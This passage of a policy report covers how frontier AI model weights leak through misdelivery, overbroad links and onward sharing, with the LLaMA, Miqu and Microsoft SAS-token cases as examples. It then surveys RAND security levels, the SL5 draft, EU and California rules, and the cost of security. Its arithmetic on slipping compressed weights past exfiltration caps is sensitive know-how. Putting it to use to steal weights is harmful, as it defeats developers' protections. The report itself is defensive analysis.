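A model can leak even when every connection is secure and every drive arrives. In a misdelivery, the transfer works as designed, but the file reaches someone who should not have it, or a proper recipient passes it on. This can happen in four ways:

- Wrong address or storage location: an engineer picks the wrong customer from a list, or copies the files to a storage area that now belongs to somebody else.
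- A link or token that grants too much: a recipient needs one file, but the link opens the whole storage account.
- Publication by mistake or too early: someone uploads the files to a public folder, or a release goes live before its planned date.
- Onward sharing: an approved recipient posts the files online or gives them to a friend.

Onward sharing is the hardest to prevent because it happens on computers the developer doesn't control. It caused both of the leaks that RAND mentions, one of Meta's LLaMA and the other of a Mistral model.

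### LLaMA and Mistral: recipients who passed the model on

Meta announced LLaMA in February 2023 and approved researchers case by case to download it. Within days, someone had posted a torrent on the anonymous message board 4chan that let people download the files from one another's computers. Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* called this the first public leak of a major technology firm's proprietary AI model. Meta didn't deny the leak. It told Vice that some people had tried to get around the approval process and, according to Fortune (2023), said it would continue its open research practices.

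An independent AI researcher known as shawwn told The Verge on 6 March that he had begun downloading the torrent, which would have taken more than 16 hours. Among the first files to arrive, he said, was the download link that Meta had sent to the leaker, who had apparently included it by accident. The link still worked, and he could download the files from Meta's servers at 220 MB per second. At that speed, the largest version, with 65 billion parameters, takes about ten minutes to download.

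He publicised the link, and Meta disabled it within two hours. He then spent 90 minutes copying the files to a Cloudflare storage service that doesn't charge for downloads, and announced the new address. He assumes that thousands of people used it. Meta had checked who applied for the model, but evidently anyone with the link could download the files.

LLaMA's weights were restricted, but LLaMA wasn't the most capable model of its day. shawwn compared it to GPT-3, which OpenAI introduced in 2020.

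The Mistral model appeared on 4chan in January 2024 under the name Miqu. According to VentureBeat, some users suspected Mistral of leaking it deliberately, since the company was known for releasing models with little publicity. Around 31 January, Slashdot reported that Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, had blamed an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer. Mensch said the leaked copy was watermarked and had been quantised, which means its weights were stored in fewer bits. He also described it as an old model that Mistral had trained from Meta's freely available Llama 2.

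Mensch had a commercial reason to play down the loss. The Decoder reports that in most early user tests the leaked model matched or beat Mixtral, then Mistral's strongest open model, and that on one benchmark only GPT-4 did better. Visitors to the model's page on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, asked for the 16-bit version, and one guessed in the thread *Might consider attribution* that the leaker didn't have it. Giving customers an older, quantised copy may therefore have kept the best version private, but the leaked copy was still very useful.

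### Links and folders open to too many people

Microsoft's AI researchers published open-source image-recognition models through GitHub, a code-sharing site, with a link to the model files on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. The link contained a shared access signature (SAS) token, a signed piece of text that gives certain permissions to anyone who has it. This token gave access to the entire storage account.

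Wiz, the security company that found the link, reports in *38TB of data accidentally exposed by Microsoft AI researchers* that the account held 38 TB of private data. This included backups of two employees' computers, with passwords, secret keys and more than 30,000 internal messages. Microsoft (2023) says the link exposed no customer data. The models were already public, and neither company mentions closed frontier weights among the private files.

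The link went onto GitHub on 20 July 2020 with an expiry date of 5 October 2021. The day after it expired, someone extended it to 2051. Wiz reported the link on 22 June 2023 and Microsoft disabled it two days later, so the data had been exposed for almost three years. An expiry date gives staff a reason to look at a link again, but they can also just extend it, as happened here.

Microsoft's scan of public code had detected the link, but the company wrongly marked the finding as a false positive. The storage account's settings did not show the token, because users can create this kind of token without Azure recording it. Microsoft says that neither Azure storage nor the token feature had a vulnerability, while Wiz blames the lack of monitoring and central control. Wiz has the better argument, because a product that lets one person share 38 TB for decades without leaving a record makes a researcher's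 mistake very hard to find.

The token also allowed anyone to delete or overwrite files. Wiz points out that the model files were in a format that can run code when opened. An attacker could therefore have replaced the models with malicious versions and infected the computers of people who trusted Microsoft's page. Neither company reports that this happened.

In March 2026 Anthropic exposed documents about an unreleased frontier model, Claude Mythos, but not its weights. The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026) attributes the exposure to a default setting in Anthropic's publishing system that made uploaded files public. Nearly 3,000 internal files, including a draft announcement of the model, were open to anyone. According to Mint's *Meet Claude Mythos*, a security researcher found the draft, and Anthropic blamed human error and closed access once it learned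 of the problem. Versions of the draft reportedly still appeared elsewhere online. An engineer who put a model file in a storage system with the same default could expose the weights just as easily.

### Why encryption doesn't prevent misdelivery

Encryption keeps a file from people who don't have the key, but the recipient of a misdelivered file often has the key or doesn't need it. TLS encrypts a transfer for the machine at the other end. If that machine belongs to the wrong customer, its certificate is still genuine, so the transfer succeeds. A storage service decrypts its files for anyone with a valid link, so encrypting the disks would not have kept strangers out of Microsoft's account. An approved customer needs the key to run the model, so an employee there may be able to save an unencrypted copy.

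Encrypting the file itself can help if it goes to the wrong address, because the unintended recipient gets only ciphertext. But this depends on how the sender chooses the key. If the software takes both the delivery address and the recipient's public key from the same customer record, an engineer who opens the wrong record will send the model to a customer who can decrypt it.

### Checks that catch a mistake before the model leaves

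| Precaution | Wrong address | Link that grants too much | Accidental publication | Onward sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirming the recipient by a second channel | Yes | No | No | No |
| Encrypting to one named machine | Yes, if staff check the key separately | Yes | Yes, for the encrypted file | Partly |
| Short-lived, narrow permissions | Limits the damage | Yes | No | Only stops reuse of the link |
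| A second person's approval | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| A test transfer | Yes | Yes | Yes, if someone tests public access | No |
| Copies marked by recipient | No | No | No | Helps trace the source |

To confirm the recipient, the sender can call a phone number listed in the contract and check the delivery address and the hash of the recipient's public key. Calling a number from the email that requested the files would not confirm the recipient, because if the email was forged, the forger could answer.

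As with a shipped drive, the developer can also encrypt the model's data key so that only one machine's hardware security module can decrypt it. Attested key release adds a check of that machine's software before the key is released. An employee who forwards the download then shares only ciphertext, but an administrator could still copy the weights from an ordinary server's memory.

Microsoft recommends that a link give access to as few files as possible, grant only the permissions the recipient needs and expire within an hour. A 2 TB model takes 4.4 hours to send at 1 Gbit/s, but the developer can keep to that limit by splitting it into 400 files of 5 GB. Each file takes 40 seconds to send, and the recipient's software can request a new link for each one. The developer can then stop a mistaken transfer before the recipient has a complete set.

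Azure can also restrict a link to particular IP addresses. A similar restriction on Meta's link would probably have stopped shawwn from using it, though the torrent would have kept spreading. Wiz suggests using a separate storage account for anything shared with outsiders, so that an overly broad link can't expose private files.

A second person should approve the transfer after seeing the actual address, the list of files and the link's permissions. Someone who sees only "Send model to customer?" can't spot a wrong address and will probably click yes.

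A test transfer works like this:

1. The sender creates a harmless file of random numbers and sends it by the planned route, with the planned permissions.
2. The recipient computes the file's hash and reads it back over the phone.
3. A colleague with no account tries to open the file from outside the company.
4. The colleague uses the recipient's link to look for any other files it opens.
5. If the recipient got the file and the colleague found nothing unexpected, the software sends the model with exactly the same settings.

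Step 4 could have revealed the Microsoft mistake within minutes, and step 3 would catch a default like Anthropic's. The software should reuse the tested settings automatically, because an engineer who retypes the address could make a new mistake.

Marking each recipient's copy differently can help identify whose copy leaked. The LLaMA torrent accidentally included the leaker's own download link, which shawwn assumes Meta could match to a name on its list. A match would identify the approved applicant but wouldn't prove who posted the files. A forensic watermark is harder to delete than a stray link, though a careful thief might still remove it. Two recipients could also look for the watermark by comparing the weights in their copies. Mensch mentioned the watermark in the leaked Mistral model but didn't say whether it had helped identify the customer.

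### What takedown requests achieved after the LLaMA leak

Once a readable model is public, the developer can close the original link and revoke keys, but existing copies keep working. A torrent has no central store to shut down, because people who have downloaded the files can send them to others. If 1,000 people have a copy and legal pressure makes 950 of them delete it, the remaining 50 can still supply anyone who wants one.

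Meta tried to limit the spread of LLaMA with copyright claims. Hugging Face employee osanseviero announced one such claim in *Legal issue(s)* and invited Meta and the page's owner to discuss it in public. On 20 March 2023, two weeks after shawwn's interview, a company acting for Meta sent GitHub a notice about his download repository, llama-dl. Meta (2023) claimed in the notice that all or most of other users' copies of the repository also infringed its rights. GitHub applied the notice to the whole network of 403 repositories.

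The number counts code repositories, not copies of the model. Because shawwn's download script fetched the weights from Cloudflare, removing the script from GitHub didn't delete the weights or any copies people had already downloaded.

The removal was also temporary. Plagiarism Today's *3 Count* reports that the user filed a counter-notice saying the material didn't qualify for copyright protection. GitHub restored it, and Meta apparently took no further legal action. GitHub says it waits 10 to 14 days after a counter-notice before restoring material, and US law lets the complainant prevent this by going to court. If Meta had sued, it would have risked a ruling on whether copyright covers numbers produced by a training program, and it would have been defending its own copyright while critics accused it of training on other people's works without permission. Meta has since released most of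 its Llama models openly, so it had little reason to keep fighting over an old one.

Takedown requests are still worth sending for a commercial model. Large hosting sites usually comply, and established companies are unlikely to build products on weights they have no right to use. The requests do little against a criminal or a spy service, which needs only one copy and won't keep it on a public site. A request may also confirm that the leaked files are genuine.

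### Giving partners a copy or access to a hosted model

If Meta had kept LLaMA on its own servers and let researchers send requests to it, no researcher could have posted the weights. In a letter (US Senate, 2023), Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley asked Meta whether it had considered this approach, or a restricted environment where researchers could run the model. They also asked how many researchers had received the weights.

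The risk of a leak rises with the number of partners that hold a copy of the model. If each partner independently had a 1 per cent chance of leaking its copy in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year would be about 5 per cent with five partners and about 40 per cent with 50.

With hosted access, the developer also keeps its usual safeguards and can correct a fault for everyone at once. Blumenthal and Hawley argued that companies can update and control centralised models more effectively than open ones. Anthropic's leaked drafts described a cautious hosted rollout for Mythos, starting with a few early-access customers and gradually expanding through the company's online interface. If a customer has only hosted access, its employees could leak answers or a password but not the weights, and the developer can cancel the password.

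The senators also acknowledged the case for sharing full copies, which allow research, testing and joint development that closed systems make harder. Researchers who study a model's internal workings may need its weights. A laboratory with an air-gapped network can't send requests to an outside server, and a hospital may not want to send patient records to one. A copy also lets a researcher repeat an experiment years later, even if the developer has changed or withdrawn the hosted version.

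Another weakness of hosted access is that users can't normally tell which model answered them. A provider could switch to a cheaper model, and a safety tester can't be sure that the model it examined is the one the public gets. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) describes a possible solution called FlashProve, which Anthropic built with outside collaborators. It produces a cryptographic proof that a particular model generated a particular reply, and the user can check the proof without having the weights.

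FlashProve requires too much computation to use for every answer. In tests on a 400-billion-parameter model, it needed about 72 times as much work per processor as ordinary use. A proof for a 1,024-token request takes up 18.78 MB, thousands of times the size of the text, so a provider with strict limits on outgoing data would have to allow for it. FlashProve also comes with no guarantee that its paper, formally checked protocol and running code all match.

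Spot checks would take much less computation. If a provider substituted another model for 10 per cent of its answers, a user who demanded proofs for 30 randomly chosen answers would have about a 96 per cent chance of catching it, as long as the provider couldn't predict which answers would be checked.

Hosted access is better for partners who only need the model's outputs, including most customers and many safety testers. A copy makes sense for an air-gapped site or for research that depends on the weights, though even then a smaller or older model may be enough. Before sending any copy, the developer should decide whether it could accept the model becoming public.

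## What laws, standards and developers' policies require

Developers that keep their weights secret mostly decide for themselves how well to guard them. RAND and the SL5 Task Force have written detailed security measures, but companies don't have to follow them. The EU and California have binding laws on advanced models, but these laws are much less specific about protecting the files.

### RAND's measures, level by level

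RAND's levels are cumulative, so a system at SL4 also needs everything required at SL1 to SL3. RAND offers the measures as a way to compare systems, not as a complete standard or a compliance regime.

| Level | Stored weights | Weights being sent or copied | Data leaving the systems that hold them |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | At least 128-bit encryption, and a log of who had access | The same encryption on any untrusted network | No cap |
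| SL2 | On servers only, with 256-bit encryption and managed keys | No plaintext on public or unencrypted channels; staff search for improper copies or block them | No cap |
| SL3 | A few central locations, on machines with no less secure uses | Several people approve each full copy | A cap for researchers who run their own code on the weights, such as 1 per cent of the weights' size a year |
| SL4 | A physically separate system, away from untrusted devices | Confidential computing that also resists physical attacks | A hardware cap on all network connections, such as 5 per cent a year in total |
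| SL5 | A completely isolated network, or a device like a hardware security module | Only small encrypted media or the special device may leave the isolated network | 50 GB a month in total from the isolated network |

SL1 requires encryption only on untrusted networks, so a company that trusted its leased fibre could send unencrypted weights over it and still comply. The MUSCULAR case shows that this gap is serious. SL2 closes it by banning plaintext weights from every unencrypted channel.

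The caps at the higher levels are very low. Five per cent of a 2 TB model is 100 GB a year, or about 25 kbit/s, less than half the speed of a dial-up modem. That would serve about 9,000 customers who each receive ten pages of text a day. A service with 100 million such customers would need about 11,000 separate protected systems, each with its own cap, and a thief who controlled all of them could send out the whole model in a day.

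Because a thief could compress the weights, RAND advises developers to assume that the useful part of a model is at least ten times smaller than the file, and to set caps on outgoing data accordingly. With that adjustment, a copy compressed 16-fold would take more than 12 years to leave an SL4 system, rather than 15 months.

One of RAND's examples for SL3 allows much more output than RAND's suggested cap of 1 per cent. It gives each approved researcher 1 GB of output a month and limits the number of accounts to, say, 50. One researcher would need more than 40 years to copy a trillion-parameter model stored at half a byte per weight. But an intruder who controlled all 50 accounts could copy it in ten months, because together the accounts are allowed 600 GB a year, 30 times the suggested cap. The developer should therefore also cap the accounts' combined output.

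The SL5 limit of 50 GB a month also adds up to 600 GB a year, but several people must review everything that leaves, and each disc or drive may hold at most a hundredth of the full weights. A thief with a 125 GB compressed copy of the 2 TB model would therefore have to get seven discs past the reviewers over three months.

RAND's experts argued heatedly about these caps. Some considered them extremely useful and easy to fit into normal work, while others thought they would be ineffective and would severely disrupt it. Both groups could be right about different systems, since a cap that suits a research network would shut down a video service.

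RAND also requires two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5, each able to protect the weights if all the others fail. If an attacker had an independent 10 per cent chance of breaking each layer, the chance of breaking two would be 1 in 100, and of breaking four, 1 in 10,000. In practice, one corrupt administrator or one flaw in a shared component could defeat several layers at once.

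### The SL5 Task Force's draft

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025, is trying to make SL5, RAND's highest security level, achievable. Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, described the group as around 40 people who wanted US developers to have the option of SL5 within three years. In March 2026, Thiergart and colleagues published version 0.1 of a standard, with a target of 2028 or 2029. They assume an attack by the equivalent of 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion.

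The draft places the weights in "weight enclaves", small isolated networks inside a larger air-gapped one. Only tested and signed code may run there, and hardware limits how fast data can leave. Each enclave must fit inside a single building, and no network may connect two enclaves directly. Data too large to send within the outgoing limit must be moved on encrypted physical media.

This rule would make couriers part of ordinary operations, because the limit would slow the developer's own transfers as well as a thief's. At 25 kbit/s, sending a 2 TB model to a second enclave would take 20 years. Training one model across several sites would also be much harder, since the sites have to exchange updates constantly. Thiergart and colleagues suggest that some kinds of training might work with one exchange a day, carried on a physical drive, but they call the idea speculative.

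The larger air-gapped network may still connect buildings over long distances. The draft requires each of these links to have two encryption devices from different suppliers, connected in series, so that a flaw or hidden backdoor in one doesn't expose the traffic. When network traffic from an enclave leaves the secure area, it must run through a hardened, alarmed conduit, even if it is encrypted.

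Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether even several encryption devices would keep out the most capable states. The US government allows Top Secret material to be sent over approved electronic systems, but its agencies and contractors can use NSA-certified equipment that other companies can't normally get. If the government gave developers access to that equipment, the case for moving everything on physical drives would be weaker.

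The draft has other gaps that a developer can't close alone. Current NVIDIA accelerators rely on the server's CPU for part of their protection, and changing the chips would take years. Thiergart and colleagues also doubt that a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help.

### The EU's AI Act and Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires adequate cybersecurity for the most advanced general-purpose models, which it classifies as having "systemic risk", and for the buildings and machines that hold them. It presumes that a model falls into this category if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The requirement took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce it a year later.

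The Act doesn't explain what adequate cybersecurity means. The safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) gives one interpretation. According to the European Commission (2025), providers can rely on this chapter to show that they comply with the Act. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that the Code is voluntary but may shape what other countries expect of developers.

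A company that signs the chapter commits to keeping the risks from "unauthorised releases, unauthorised access, and/or model theft" at an acceptable level. It must set a Security Goal that specifies which attackers its defences should stop. These must include insiders, as well as outsiders who don't work for a state. The company decides whether to add state attackers, taking into account what its models can do, so a signatory could comply without preparing for attacks by intelligence agencies.

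According to an analysis of the Code by the Dutch organisation ALLAI (2025), the required measures include protecting unreleased model parameters and defending against insiders. The Code's security appendix covers most of the stages at which a model can leak. Its measures include a register of every device and location that holds the weights, encryption during storage and transport, decryption only into temporary memory for legitimate use, and confidential computing where appropriate. A company may substitute other measures if they achieve the same objectives.

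The commitment doesn't apply to a model that is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download. This exemption is sensible for ordinary chatbots but harder to apply to a specialist model that writes poor essays and yet outperforms every open-weight model in virology. A developer should compare dangerous abilities separately before relying on the exemption.

For all other models, the measures stay in place until the company publishes the weights or securely deletes them. The measures therefore still cover retired models, including copies on forgotten backup tapes.

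Signatories to the Code of Practice report to the AI Office on their models and security measures. If someone copies the weights out in a serious breach, the company normally has five days after learning of it to send its first report. The EU Artificial Intelligence Act's *Overview of the Code of Practice* says that signatories must keep detailed safety records for at least ten years, but they publish only summaries, and only when this helps reduce risk. The AI Office can therefore learn far more than the public about how a company stores and sends its weights.

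### California's SB 53

California's governor signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The law covers models whose training took more than 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the EU's threshold. MultiState (2025) calls it largely a transparency law and notes that its fuller reporting duties apply only to developers with revenue above $500 million.

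Each of these large developers must publish a framework that describes, among other things, how it protects unreleased weights. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), a law firm, summarises the duty as securing them against "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties". This covers theft by employees and outside hackers, and arguably an engineer sending the weights to the wrong customer. The developer must review the framework at least once a year.

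SB 53 sets no minimum standard for that protection. It doesn't mention encryption methods, limits on outgoing data or couriers, and a developer could comply by accurately describing a fairly weak system. But the developer must follow its own framework, and the state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a violation. According to the California State Senate, the law's purpose was to turn the industry's voluntary commitments into law and hold every large developer to them.

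Developers may also leave details out of what they publish. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists cybersecurity, trade secrets and national security among the permitted reasons. Some secrecy is reasonable, because a thief who knew the limit on outgoing data could copy the weights slowly enough to stay under it. But the omissions make the framework a poor guide for customers, who can't tell whether a vaguely described system is strong, and SB 53 doesn't require an outside audit of the system's strength.

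California's duty to report incidents has a large gap. The State Assembly's analysis of the bill lists the exfiltration of weights as a "critical safety incident", but only if it results in certain harms, which the final law limits to death or bodily injury. Under this definition, a developer would not have to report the theft if a foreign spy service copied a frontier model and used it quietly. The EU Code is better here because it treats the theft itself as the incident.

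Large developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally, according to the law firm ZwillGen. This is useful for weight security because a company's most valuable model may be one it hasn't released and that outsiders don't know about.

### What companies have promised, and who has checked

RAND observed in 2024 that several developers had published policies tying stronger safeguards to more capable models. Those policies often named the attackers a model should be safe from but had no concrete plans for stopping them. In 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the whole EU Code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Meta must still comply with the AI Act if it offers a model in the covered category, but it has to demonstrate compliance another way.

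Most of the evidence of whether companies keep the commitments they sign comes from the companies themselves. Anthropic has described its limits on outgoing data and its two-person approvals, and OpenAI has described its offline training environments. Senior security staff from both companies also contributed to the SL5 draft, but Thiergart and colleagues say that this doesn't mean those people endorse it. Neither company commits in the draft to meeting the standard.

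Outside checks are rarer. From SL2 upward, RAND requires an accredited outside organisation to review a system and try to break in before the developer considers it secure. At SL3, the testers also get employee passwords to find out what a dishonest insider could take. A developer could publish the name of the testing firm, the level it tested against and whether the testers managed to take the weights, without revealing how the defences work. That would be better evidence than the Financial Times' unnamed sources on OpenAI's and Anthropic's security levels.

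On 30 September 2026, Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee that investigates competition with China, wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). Alper reports that he asked for data on every known attempt by China or another hostile actor to reach the companies' model weights, and for details of their defences. Khanna warned that China could erase the American lead with one theft, and that a hostile non-state group could endanger humanity.

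None of the companies immediately responded to Reuters' request for comment. Companies don't have to answer a letter from one member of Congress, and they have good reasons not to describe their weaknesses in a document that may become public. A confidential briefing would avoid that risk of disclosure. The day before the letters, President Trump said that technology executives had agreed to voluntary standards for AI.

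### The dispute over cost and delay

Some people argue that developers should start building protection against states now because it will take years. A company can't quickly add radio shielding to a finished data centre or new security circuits to a chip. RAND wrote in 2024 that sufficient security might require investments "starting today", well beyond what companies were on course to make. Thiergart and colleagues are most concerned about a developer that is close to automating AI research, because whoever stole its model would get a research workforce as well as a product.

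One objection to this security is that it would slow the research it is meant to protect. The draft bans interactive coding inside the enclaves, so a researcher who wants to run one new line of code on the weights must first have it tested and signed. RAND expects SL4 to require a security team of about 100 people with the power to overrule product managers. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found that protecting research ideas from leading states could also require limits on remote work, travel and communication. The newsletter writer multipliercg reports in *Securing AI from exfiltration* that developers' security teams want stronger protection but are trying not to slow the work.

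Critics add that the lead being protected may be small. The House Homeland Security Committee found that Chinese open-weight models are spreading through the American economy partly because they perform nearly as well as frontier models. If a free model will match a secret one in a few months, stealing the secret one gives the thief only a few months' advantage.

Whether extra security is worth the delay it causes depends on the length of the developer's lead. Suppose the security slows research by a fraction *s*, so the developer loses *12s* months of progress a year. Without it, a theft that wipes out a lead of *L* months would happen with probability *p* in a given year. If the security stops the theft completely, it preserves more of the lead on average than the delay takes away when *pL > 12s*.

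| Slowdown | Lead | Yearly chance of theft that justifies the security |
|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 6 months | Above 20 per cent |
| 10 per cent | 3 months | Above 40 per cent |
| 2 per cent | 6 months | Above 4 per cent |

Nobody knows *p*. The slowdown is also uncertain, and RAND's experts disagreed most about the measures that would reduce productivity the most. But developers could measure the slowdown by having one research team work under the stricter rules for a few months.

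Supporters of stronger security would object that the formula counts only commercial competition. A stolen model that helps someone make a biological weapon does harm even if the developer loses no customers. They can also argue that a lead of a few months will matter far more once AI systems do much of the research, since the leader could use those months to pull further ahead.

Model weights are still worth protecting even though rivals can use distillation to train an imitation without the files, as long as the developer sells access to the model. The imitation may lack some of the original's abilities, and the developer can at least block a customer who seems to be training one. Developers also have good reason to limit distillation.

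A more pessimistic objection is that companies will never accept the isolation and supply-chain rules, and will instead adopt something weaker and call it equivalent. Some of RAND's experts believe nothing can stop the most capable states, but even if they are right, better security would make each attempt more expensive and stop many weaker attackers. Outside testing is essential because companies might adopt weak substitutes, and one that claims SL5 without such testing could give its government false confidence.

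The Task Force proposes that developers build the facilities and order the hardware for SL5 now, but keep working normally until they decide that a model needs full protection. It wants the switch to SL5 to take no more than six months. This seems the best answer to the objection about delay, because developers would start early on the work that takes years and postpone the rules that slow researchers down.

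Six months is still a long time to spend moving to the new system if the developer's lead is no longer than that, and a spy service could take the model during the move. Pressure from competitors would also tempt the developer to put off the decision. The developer should therefore agree in advance on a result that would trigger the move, such as a model passing a particular test of automated research, and choose one it expects to reach at least six months before it needs the protection.
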